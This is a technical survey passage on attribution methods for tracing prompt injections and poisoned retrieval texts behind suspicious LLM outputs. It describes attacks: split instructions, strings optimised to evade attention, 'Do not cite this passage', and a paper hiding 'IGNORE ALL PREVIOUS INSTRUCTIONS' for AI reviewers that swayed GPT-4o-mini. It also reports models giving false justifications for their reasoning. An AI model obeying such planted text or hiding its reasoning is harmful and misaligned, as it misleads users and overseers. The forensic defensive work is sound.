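In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could find an instruction planted in a text, using three sets of attacks on small models. ContextCite gave the planted sentence the highest score in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks, in 85% of 22 attacks that used computer-optimised strings of characters, and in 90 of 91 attacks that wrapped an instruction in such a string. The pooled rate is about 95%, but most of the cases come from the easiest set.

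In one of the misses, the model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted string, so that sentence was probably the real cause.

In later, harder tests, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in documents averaging 10,000 to 18,000 words, and had each method report five passages. ContextCite's precision, the share of reported passages that were malicious, was 0.72 to 0.90, even with 500 perturbations per answer. Repeating the instruction may explain part of the shortfall.

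### When either of two passages is enough

Suppose an attacker plants two passages, and either one alone makes the model give the attacker's answer. Let the value function be 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Its value is 1 when the prompt contains either passage or both, and 0 when it contains neither.

Removing either of the two passages leaves the value at 1, so leave-one-out scores each passage 1 − 1 = 0 and misses both causes of the answer. The Shapley value averages each passage's contribution over the orders in which the passages can be added. The first passage added raises the value from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each passage comes first in half the orders, so each scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

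Sometimes the answer needs both passages. A model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if it reads that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. Leave-one-out works well in this case, but running the model on each passage alone finds nothing:

| Score of each passage | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
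| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value finds the passages in both cases but does not distinguish between the cases. The difference matters for the repair because, if either passage is enough to produce the answer, the operator has to remove both.

More copies make the problem worse. With five interchangeable passages, each has a Shapley value of 0.2. In a linear fit to randomly halved contexts, a copy makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in one version out of 16, so its weight is about 0.06. The attacker's answer disappears only when all five are absent, which happens in one version out of 32, or about once in a ContextCite run with 32 versions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their linear fit would fail when many sources repeat the same information, and suggested checking its predictions on a few versions held back from the fit.

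The measurements agree with the arithmetic for leave-one-out. In the test with five copies of an instruction, its precision was between 0.17 and 0.21.

### Narrowing the search

Shapley values handle repetition better, but estimating them for 200 passages takes thousands of runs on a long prompt. TracLLM reduces the cost by scoring groups of passages first. If the investigator wants the top K passages, the program does the following:

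1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group as if it were a single part.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and K = 5, the search scores eight groups of 25 in the first round and at most ten groups in each later round. It ends after six rounds, with at most 58 group scores in total.

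TracLLM also changes the scoring. It adds the groups in 20 random orders but averages only the largest fifth of each group's contributions, because a group may matter only when another is already present. With five interchangeable passages, each comes first in a fifth of all orders, so its score rises from 0.2 to about 1. The final score is the highest of this average, the leave-one-out score and the score for the passage alone. These scores rank passages well, but they are no longer Shapley values and do not add up to the total change.

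TracLLM's main advantage over ordinary Shapley estimates is speed. On long stories, Shapley estimates from 20 orderings of the passages had a precision of 0.93 and took about 70 minutes per answer on a server with four A100 processors. TracLLM had a precision of 0.96 and took 11 minutes. Deleting the passages TracLLM found also stopped most attacks. On a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 3%.

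But running the model on each passage alone did about as well in the main injection tests and took around five seconds. Those tests suit this shortcut because every planted instruction was enough by itself to produce the suspicious answer. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested an attack split across two passages. One said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and the other told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. The shortcut found 14% of these passages, while TracLLM found 95%. An attacker who knows that investigators use the shortcut could easily split an instruction this way.

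Wang and colleagues also prove that, if K is large enough, TracLLM with Shapley values finds every responsible passage when any one of them alone can produce the answer or when all of them are needed together. Real attacks can fall between these two cases, and an investigator rarely knows how many passages to look for. They therefore propose deleting the top K passages, asking the model again and repeating until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.1 rounds on average.

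### Comparing whole outputs

gSMILE, which Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, describe, needs only the model's text. It removes or replaces words in the prompt, collects a new output each time, and measures how far that output has moved from the original. The measure is the Wasserstein distance between the two texts' word vectors, roughly the least total movement that would turn one set of vectors into the other. Rewording an answer with close synonyms therefore costs little, whereas BLEU would penalise it.

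The program then fits a linear surrogate h much as LIME does, by minimising

Σⱼ wⱼ × [ h(zⱼ) − Δⱼ ]².

Here zⱼ records which words perturbation j kept, and Δⱼ, the distance between the outputs, replaces LIME's probability. The locality weight wⱼ depends on the Wasserstein distance between the prompts. The surrogate's coefficients show which words change the output most. They measure change in any direction, so a word with a high coefficient did not necessarily push the model towards the suspicious answer.

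There is little evidence that gSMILE works on anomalous outputs. Dehghani and colleagues scored single words in short prompts such as "What is the meaning of life?", not passages in long ones, and they planted no malicious text. On ten prompts, the scores matched the words they had marked as important with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, but those marks reflect human judgement rather than which words affected the model's output. They tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, which are all now old.

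The linear surrogate's fit is also a concern. For GPT-3.5, the surrogate explained 71% of the weighted variation with 32 perturbations, but only 43% with 256. A small sample is easy to fit, and the weaker fit on the larger one suggests that the words' effects do not simply add up. The same method could in principle score passages instead of words, but that would need its own test.

### Reading the model's attention

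AttnTrace, a later method from the group behind TracLLM, uses attention weights, which the model computes anyway, instead of measuring the effect of each removal. As a language model processes a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of one over that token and the ones before it. These weights determine how much information flows from each token.

The simplest approach is to average the attention weights between the answer's tokens and each passage's tokens over all heads and layers. Wang and colleagues found two problems with this. First, attention concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, so averaging over the whole passage obscures the signal. Second, passages that push towards the same answer share the attention. If m tokens match equally well, none can receive more than 1/m of the weight. Repetition therefore lowers a passage's attention score, much as it lowers Shapley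 values.

AttnTrace addresses both problems:

1. Draw a random 40% of the passages.
2. Feed the model the instruction, these passages and the original answer.
3. Average the attention from the answer to each token, over all heads, layers and answer tokens.
4. Score each passage by the mean of its five highest token values.
5. Repeat for 30 random subsets and average each passage's scores.

If five of 50 passages are malicious, a subset that contains one of them contains on average about 1.6 of the other four, so each malicious passage competes with fewer others for attention.

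AT2, an earlier method by Cohen-Wang and two co-authors, keeps the full context and learns from training examples how much weight to give each attention head. Wang and colleagues compared both methods with the removal methods on Llama-3.1-8B. For the injection tests, they reused the long documents with five planted instructions. For the tests of planted falsehoods, they added to a database five false texts per question, each able to produce the attacker's answer by itself. The model then read the 50 texts that a search returned. The HotpotQA database held 5.2 million texts, and the tests used 100 target questions. They had each method return five passages.

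| Method | Precision, injected instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | Precision, false texts (HotpotQA) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

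On HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds, while TracLLM took more than 100. On MuSiQue, AttnTrace's recall was 0.81, mostly because it could report only five passages and about six were malicious, since some instructions were split across two passages.

AttnTrace is more accurate than TracLLM mainly on planted falsehoods. With a second model, Qwen-2-7B, the two methods scored the same on injected instructions, but on HotpotQA AttnTrace scored 0.99 and TracLLM 0.89. AttnTrace was not always the best method. RAGOrigin, a method for systems that retrieve documents from a database, scored 0.97 on HotpotQA in half the time. But it rates each text independently, and when attackers spread one instruction over four passages, its precision on MuSiQue was 0.33, compared with 0.78 for AttnTrace.

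High attention does not prove that a passage caused the answer, so the deletion results are more persuasive. When the prompt contained three planted instructions, removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest cut the attack success rate on MuSiQue from 77% to 1%. How well attention works may depend on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that simply averaging attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

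An attacker might also try to write an instruction that works without attracting attention. Wang and colleagues optimised short strings of tokens for this purpose on 50 questions. The attacks still succeeded at least 94% of the time, and AttnTrace found every one of them. The test covered only one way of optimising the strings, so a better attack may exist.

Asking a strong model to cite the passages behind an answer takes far less computation than most of these methods. In the TracLLM tests, GPT-4o achieved a precision of 0.88 on HotpotQA this way, better than TracLLM. But the citations are less reliable when the prompt contains malicious instructions. When Wang and colleagues added the words "Do not cite this passage" to the false texts, precision fell to 0.55.

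### Hidden instructions in papers, and tracing before detection

Wang and colleagues tried AttnTrace on one of the research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. They extracted the text from the PDF, including any words too small or pale for a person to see, and asked GPT-4o-mini for a review. The review strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace divided the 18,350 words into 100-word passages and took 36 seconds to score them. The highest-scoring passage contained the hidden instruction, which began "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS".

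This shows the method can work on a real document, but a simple text search would have found that phrase too. Traceback would be more useful for finding an instruction written in ordinary academic prose. The test also covered only one paper, and Wang and colleagues knew what they were looking for.

Traceback can also help a detector that performs poorly on long text. Wang and colleagues ran DataSentinel, which detects injected instructions, on the full MuSiQue contexts, and it flagged all of them, including the clean ones. When they ran it on only the three passages that AttnTrace identified as contributing most to the answer, the false-alarm rate fell from 100% to 6%, and the detector missed between 0% and 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack type. With a second detector, AttentionTracker, false alarms fell from 13% to 6%, and misses of the simplest attack fell from 64% to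 21%.

DataSentinel was not trained on long contexts, so part of the gain comes from giving it short ones. The same weakness affects PromptLocate, which relies on a detector to find the injection. On MuSiQue, PromptLocate marked an average of 1,173 tokens as injected, of which 1,093 were clean.

A false-alarm rate of 6% is still too high for screening ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. Tracing also can't start until the model has answered, and AttnTrace then takes another 10 to 20 seconds or more, although running the subsets in parallel would shorten this. The combination is better suited to auditing answers that already look suspicious than to blocking attacks as they arrive.

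### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Commercial providers do not reveal their models' attention weights, so Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a closed model's prompt and answer, and traced the answer through Llama's attention. This worked almost as well as tracing Llama's own answers. With three planted instructions in each MuSiQue context, recall was 0.92 for answers from GPT-5, 0.87 to 0.92 for answers from five other closed models, and 0.93 for Llama's own answers.

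The approach assumes that the passages that make the open model likely to give an answer also made the closed model give it. The test favoured this assumption because each planted instruction contained the wrong answer word for word, so any competent model would connect the two. The link between passage and output is less direct if a passage changes the tone of a summary or leads the model to refuse.

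The assumption should also fail in some cases. If the closed model has a backdoor, its trigger is just an odd phrase to any model without the same backdoor, so the open model's attribution scores should not single it out. If the closed model answered from knowledge that the smaller open model lacks, the scores may credit a passage that played no part. The closed model may also have received a system prompt that the investigator cannot see, and no method can score missing text.

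An investigator can check the result by removing the suspected passages and asking the closed model the question again. For GPT-5, removing the five passages that Llama's attention ranked highest reduced the attack success rate from 60% to zero. This check takes only a few calls and tests the model that produced the answer.

The alternative is to measure the closed model directly by comparing its answers across different versions of the prompt. TracLLM with BLEU did this for GPT-4o-mini and found 95% of the malicious passages when two were needed together. But with 20 orders per round and 200 passages, it needs roughly a thousand calls to explain one answer. It makes sense to use the open model to find suspicious passages and save the paid calls for testing them.

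## Checking whether an explanation is reliable for a large model

An attribution program returns a full list of scores even when they describe the model poorly. On a large language model, the scores can be wrong for several reasons, and a check that detects one fault can miss another.

### Too few model calls

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 words takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 model calls, or twelve days at one call per second, if the program stores each result and reuses it. Naudot and colleagues calculate that a program that calls the model again for every term of the formula needs n × 2ⁿ calls for n words, or about 21 million for 20 words.

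Sampling reduces the number of calls but makes the scores noisy. The error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the noise takes four times as many calls. If 1,000 calls give each word's score a standard error of 0.04, an operator would need about 32,000 calls to distinguish two words whose true scores differ by 0.02. Sampling can find the one word that dominates an output with a reasonable number of calls, but a ranking of the twenty words below it may be mostly noise. Running the program again with a different random seed shows how far down the list the order holds.

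The usual remedy is to search from large groups down to small ones, as TracLLM does. Naudot and colleagues also describe a sliding window, which computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring words at a time and leaves the rest of the text in place. With 20 words and a window of three, this takes at most 18 × 8 = 144 model calls. The method can capture a joint effect between adjacent words, but not between words at opposite ends of a page. The scores also may not add up to the total change, and two words that contribute equally can get different scores.

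### Damaged text

Attribution scores computed by removing words partly reflect how the model responds to broken text, not only to the missing words. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call a systematic response of this kind missingness bias. Their main example is a brain scan classifier that finds the tumour in a whole scan but labels the scan "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of it, even though the tumour is still clearly visible. LIME or SHAP would then attribute the diagnosis to the irrelevant parts.

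Altering an input may take it outside the model's training data more easily for text than for images. *Noiser* (2025) argues that an image with a little local noise still looks like an image, while changing even one token can make a text unlike anything the model saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that gradient methods have the same problem with all-zero baselines.

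An operator can measure the bias on a few hundred ordinary texts by comparing how often the classifier gives each label to the intact texts and to copies with random words removed. Sridhar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies:

bias = Σ q(y) × ln [ q(y) / p(y) ],

where p(y) is the share of intact texts with label y and q(y) is the share of damaged ones. If the classifier splits intact reviews evenly between positive and negative but calls 80% of the damaged ones negative, the bias is 0.19. With no shift it is zero. The measure has blind spots: errors in opposite directions cancel out, and if one of the labels is "neutral", a shift towards it is the right response to losing words.

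Their remedy, MCal, corrects the model's logits without changing the model. It multiplies the logits by a small matrix and adds a constant to each, choosing these numbers so that texts with words removed get the same labels as the intact originals. A two-label classifier needs only six numbers, and fitting them cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local optimum. The bias grows with the share of words removed, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each removal rate. In their tests on scans, medical exam questions and patient records, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did.

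The evidence that MCal improves explanations is narrower, since Sridhar and colleagues show better LIME and SHAP scores only on brain scans. MCal assumes that a label should stay the same when parts of the input are removed, which is reasonable on average but wrong for a text whose label depends on one removed word. It also needs logits, which many commercial providers withhold. *Noiser* instead adds noise to the word vectors, too little to change the model's prediction, but this requires access to the vectors.

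Some attribution methods also favour particular words or positions regardless of the text's meaning. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on an older and a newer BERT-type classifier. On the older model, the position bias appeared mostly towards the end of the input. The newer model was not reliably less biased, and the method that disagreed most with the others was also the most biased. To check for position bias, an investigator can move the suspicious sentence elsewhere in the document and see whether its score stays high.

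People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a model from an untrusted supplier needs stricter testing than one trained in-house.

### Effects that need several words together

Additive scores cannot show that words matter only in combination, as in "not bad". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which doesn't show that the praise depends on having both.

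Scoring every combination soon becomes impossible. A text of 100 words contains about 79 million groups of up to five words. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few of these groups usually matter. It fits the surrogate

v̂(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

where S is the set of words kept and the sum runs over a short list of word groups T. Each term is positive when an even number of the group's words remain and negative when an odd number remain. For a group of one word, this is an ordinary additive score. For a larger group, F(T) captures how much the effect of each word depends on the others.

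SPEX finds the groups using error-correcting codes, which are also used to repair messages sent over a noisy line. It chooses which words to mask according to such a code, so that each important group produces its own pattern of changes in the model's outputs, and then decodes the patterns. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, this takes about 3,840 × log₂ n runs for n words, or roughly 25,000 for 100 words. SPEX handles inputs of about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier interaction methods were limited to around 20.

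The SPEX paper includes an anomalous output from GPT-4o mini. The model was told that a runaway trolley was heading away from five people and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP, which scores each word separately, gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that these two words acted together with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer. Those four words are central to the famous version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people, so the model may have answered that version instead. The SHAP scores gave much less indication of this.

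Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that important groups tend to be nested. When a group of three words matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too. In 20 texts and captions, more than 80% of the next-smaller groups were also on the list of important ones. ProxySPEX therefore works as follows:

1. Mask random sets of words and record the model's output for each.
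2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Such trees learn nested effects easily.
3. Read the values F(T) off the trees and keep the largest, about 200 in their tests.

On inputs of up to 512 words, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs 15% to 25% better than an additive surrogate fitted with the lasso. Butler and colleagues also removed the words that each method ranked as most influential, and removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more. The additive surrogate stopped improving as the number of runs grew, which suggests that it was limited by ignoring the combined effects of words rather than by a lack of data.

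Both methods fail if a great many groups matter at once. Two hundred groups are also too many to read, and a 300-word text still takes nearly 20,000 runs at the largest setting tested. Random masking rarely leaves a long phrase intact. A ten-word instruction survives whole in only one version out of 1,024, so an investigator who suspects an injected instruction should score sentences or passages rather than individual words.

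A cheaper way to look for interactions is to test only pairs among the ten highest-scoring words. For words a and b, the interaction is

v(all) − v(all but a) − v(all but b) + v(all but both).

The interaction between two words is zero if their effects add up. Leave-one-out scoring already gives the scores for the full input and for the input without each word, so checking all 45 pairs of the top ten words takes 45 more model calls, each with both words removed. This check will not find a word that matters only in a group of three or more, or one whose own score is too low to reach the top ten.

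### Random answers

When a model samples its answers, Shapley scores may not add up to the total change, because the formula uses each value more than once and the value can differ between uses. With two passages, a and b, the formula adds half the value of the prompt with only a to the score for a, and subtracts half of it from the score for b. If the model gives an answer worth 0.40 the first time and 0.50 the second, these terms don't cancel, and the sum is off by 0.05.

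Naudot and colleagues worked out which axioms survive. They left out linearity, since their program never adds value functions together.

| Method | Scores add up to the total change | Equal parts score equally | Irrelevant parts score zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer each time | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley values, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
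| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The "yes" entries are weaker guarantees than they seem. Naudot and colleagues prove that a part scores zero if adding it never changes the measured answer. When the model samples, two measurements almost always differ slightly, so an irrelevant part still gets a small score by chance. Storing the answers does not prevent this, because the prompts with and without that part each have their own stored answer. Naudot and colleagues also warn that storage may make the model look less random than it is.

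Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, removes most of the randomness and makes the axioms hold again to the extent that the provider's system gives repeatable answers. The scores then explain the sequence of most probable tokens, which may not be the sequence that led to the strange output. Where the provider reveals probabilities, computing the probability of the original answer avoids sampling altogether. Otherwise, the best remedy is to average several answers for each version of the prompt. Adding a harmless sentence to the prompt and scoring it shows how large a score can arise from chance.

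In their own test, Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Shapley values computed from stored answers agreed most consistently with the standard Shapley values, and leave-one-out scores fluctuated most. However, the standard values were noisy, and the test used only one model.

### Small edits to the text

If correcting a typo changes the top word of an explanation but not the label, a reader has little reason to trust either version. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured how often this happens. They compared two encoders, which are small classifiers of the BERT type, with four generative models prompted to classify. For each model, they took 200 texts from each of three collections (short film comments, news items and full film reviews). They edited every text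 in 18 ways, using typos, deleted or shuffled words, synonyms, or translation into German and back, most at three strengths, which gave 64,800 pairs of texts. They computed leave-one-out scores for both texts in each pair and counted how often the top word changed.

| Model | Parameters | Top word changed | Top word changed, label did not | Overlap of top five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% | 0.62 |
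| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% | 0.89 |

Explanations of the generative models changed 73% less often on average than those of the encoders. The encoders kept the same label in at least 99% of cases, so a stable label does not show that the explanation is stable. In 180 paired cases on BERT, the top word changed 74% of the time with LIME and 59% of the time with leave-one-out.

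Nearly all of the difference between the encoders and the generative models came from edits that damage the text. Deleting words changed the encoders' top word in 83% of cases and the generative models' in 20%. Synonym replacement and back-translation changed it in 3% of cases or less in both groups. Some of the changes after deletions are correct, because the edit may have deleted the top word itself.

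Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their encoders are far smaller than their generative models, so the test cannot separate the effects of size and design. Tied scores could also explain the difference. A very confident model may return exactly the same probability whichever word is removed, so every word scores zero. The program breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word, which would often make a meaningless explanation look stable. Restricting the comparison to unchanged labels does not rule this out. Repeating the comparison with log-odds would help, as would reporting how many texts had ties.

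Even without ties, an explanation can be stable but wrong. An investigator rarely gets to choose the model behind a suspicious output, so switching to a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes 636 times as much compute as BERT, doesn't solve the problem. A more practical approach is to make several light edits to the suspicious text and rely only on the words that stay near the top of the attribution ranking.

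Retraining can change explanations too, and some of that instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information. If two words nearly always appear together in the training data, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first word, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about at least one of them.

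### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that extra computing does not remove. The limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, so its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output at the baseline. A linear method scores each feature by its own effect alone when the model only adds up separate effects.

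The theorem concerns what a feature's score reveals about the model's behaviour when that feature changes a little. Suppose a user must decide from the score whether the model responds to such changes. Let sensitivity be the chance of noticing a response that exists, and specificity the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. In the worst case over all the models in question,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

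A user who ignores the score and tosses a coin does equally well.

With a single feature, completeness makes the score equal to the output at the actual input minus the average output at the baseline. This difference does not depend on whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score, by changing the function only far from the input.

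The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value, with at least part of the baseline outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in a chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. The proof is for continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem does not directly cover questions about the effect of removing a word.

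Their experiments suggest that the worst case is not rare. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They then used attribution scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better on images. The experiments did not include text data.

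Users can avoid the theorem's limits in several ways. Scores are informative if the user knows more about the model, for example that it is linear. Chen and Guo's guarantee for phrases that raise the output in every context also depends on such knowledge. Plain gradients reliably answer questions about very small changes. A user who can state the question exactly can also answer it by querying the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to find out whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input.

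For text, testing a sentence's effect directly often takes much less computation. Removing the sentence and checking whether the label changes takes one extra model call. Shapley values are useful for choosing which sentence to test, but they do not replace the test.

### When reasoning or tool calls come before the answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A passage in the prompt can then affect the answer directly or through the reasoning, so its attribution score depends on how the program treats the reasoning when it removes the passage.

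Suppose an injected sentence leads an AI reviewer to write in its reasoning that a paper deserves acceptance, and the final review repeats this. If the attribution program deletes the sentence but keeps the reasoning, the review remains just as likely, so the sentence scores near zero. This score measures only the sentence's direct effect on the review. If the model has to reason again from the start without the sentence, the review changes and the sentence gets a high score, which measures its total effect. An investigator who mistakes the direct effect for the total effect will wrongly conclude that the sentence didn't influence the review.

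Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the reasoning fixed but avoid this mistake by explaining every step of it as well as the answer. Their method, AttriCoT, removes each part of the prompt and each reasoning step in turn, and records the average log-probability of every later step's tokens. It then fits, for each step t,

log-probability of step t ≈ γₜ + Σ αₛₜ × [prompt part s is present] + Σ βᵣₜ × [earlier step r is present].

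In the example, the answer would have a high β for the reasoning step about acceptance, and that step would have a high α for the injected sentence. An investigator can therefore trace the answer back to the reasoning step, and from there to the injected sentence. For ten prompt sentences and 50 reasoning steps, the method takes about 60 passes through the model, none of which generates new text.

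Wei and colleagues tested four open reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, removing the steps that AttriCoT ranked highest lowered the log-probability of later steps by 3% to 19% more than removing those ranked highest by the best version of an earlier masking method. AttriCoT had a much larger lead over asking a model to rank the steps. The drop was 1.5 to 2.3 times as large as with rankings from GPT-OSS-120B, which was given a worked example. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to score steps.

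In these models, the prompt's influence was high at the beginning of the reasoning chain, fell as the model built on its earlier reasoning, and rose again to a peak between halfway and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer, but they have not yet tested this. Either way, scores computed for the final sentence alone would miss much of the prompt's influence.

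Measuring a passage's total effect on the answer requires changing the passage and letting the model generate new reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) estimate the importance of a reasoning sentence by letting the model continue 100 times, from that sentence or from one with a different meaning, and comparing the final answers. The most influential sentences tended to be those that made a plan or went back to an earlier step. A chain of 50 sentences needs thousands of continuations, so the method is more practical for a few suspicious sentences than for a whole transcript. The same approach works for a prompt passage, by comparing how often the suspicious answer appears in a few dozen answers generated with the passage and a few dozen generated without it.

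No method that scores a model's written reasoning can show that the text reflects the computation inside the model. Wei and colleagues cite earlier findings that models don't mention hints that changed their answers, and sometimes give elaborate false justifications. If the provider hides the reasoning, the only option is to compare newly generated answers.

Tool calls add a difficulty that these experiments on mathematics, science and logic problems did not cover. Removing one passage may lead an agent to run a different search and read different pages, so the two runs no longer have the same inputs. An investigator can apply the logic of AttriCoT by replaying the recorded tool results and treating each call as an output to explain. The investigator first looks for the text that led to the harmful call, then for the earlier call that fetched that text. Measuring the total effect of removing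 a passage still requires fresh runs, which should take place in an isolated copy of the system because the agent may repeat real actions, such as sending an email.

### A test routine

Four tests check for most of these faults. An operator should run the first three on any explanation that matters and the fourth once for each combination of model, attribution method and type of document.

Start with the fit of the surrogate. Hold back about 100 perturbations that played no part in the fitting, predict the model's output for each, and compute

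R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − v̂(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²,

where v̂ is the prediction and v̄ the average output. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP scores used in this way fell below zero on long inputs. Shapley values divide up a total and do not aim to predict, so this does not make them wrong, but it does mean that adding them up is a poor guide to what happens when many words disappear. There is no accepted pass mark. A low value is a reason to look for interactions before reading the scores.

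The next step is to repeat the explanation, first changing only the random seed and then lightly editing the text. The overlap between two sets of top five words is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. Two lists with four words in common overlap by 4/6, or 0.67. Dehghani and colleagues treat the two kinds of repetition as separate checks, which is useful because more model calls will help if the lists differ between seeds, but not if they differ only between edits.

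The third test, the deletion test, measures how far the output moves when the top-scored parts are removed and the model is run again. Removing any words damages the text, so the result has to be compared with the effect of removing each of 99 random sets with the same number of parts and similar length. If removing the top three words lowers the log-odds of the suspicious label by 4.0 and no random set lowers them by more than 1.2, the explanation has found words that matter to the output. If random sets often reach 3.8, the drop comes mostly from the damage. If the scores were meaningless, the top set would have a 1% chance of beating all 99 random sets.

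Removing parts gradually is more informative. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of models that reason about pictures, ranks the input tokens by score and removes them in at most 20 groups, starting with the highest. If the ranking is good, the output changes early. The procedure keeps the generated reasoning fixed, so it tests only direct effects. For a suspicious answer from a reasoning model, the model should generate its reasoning again after at least the final deletion.

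The deletion test has two weaknesses. Removing interchangeable passages has an effect only if the operator removes them together. The test also unfairly favors methods that compute scores by deletion, because the word with the highest leave-one-out score is by definition the word whose removal lowers the value function most.

A planted trigger avoids that circularity because the operator knows the right answer in advance. The operator takes clean documents and inserts, at a random position in each, a sentence that reliably changes the output. The operator then keeps only the cases in which the output changed, runs the attribution method, and counts how often the planted sentence ranks first. With 50 passages per document, guessing would succeed 2% of the time. Even thirty successes out of thirty are compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%.

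The planted triggers should resemble the attacks the operator expects. A sentence in capital letters that begins with "ignore" is easy to find, so finding it is weak evidence that the method would find an instruction written in the style of the surrounding text. Some documents should contain several copies of a trigger, and others an instruction split between two passages, because these cases defeat different methods. If the method finds triggers at the end of a document but misses them in the middle, the operator also learns not to trust low scores for text in the middle.

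## Detecting altered text from attribution scores

An attacker who changes only a few words needs them to outweigh the rest of the text. The wrong label then depends on those words, and masking one of them may restore the right label. In an unaltered text, several words usually support the label, so masking one rarely changes it. If this difference holds in general, a program can learn to recognise altered texts from their attribution scores, without access to the originals.

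The way attacks work gives some reason to expect that attribution scores can help detect altered text. *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) describes a common attack called probability weighted word saliency (PWWS). For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that changes the classifier's probabilities most. It also measures how much the probabilities change when the word is replaced with an unknown token, which is a leave-one-out score. It uses both numbers to decide which words to replace first, and stops once the label changes. The altered text often ends up close to the decision boundary, where a small change switches the label back.

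### Attribution detectors for images

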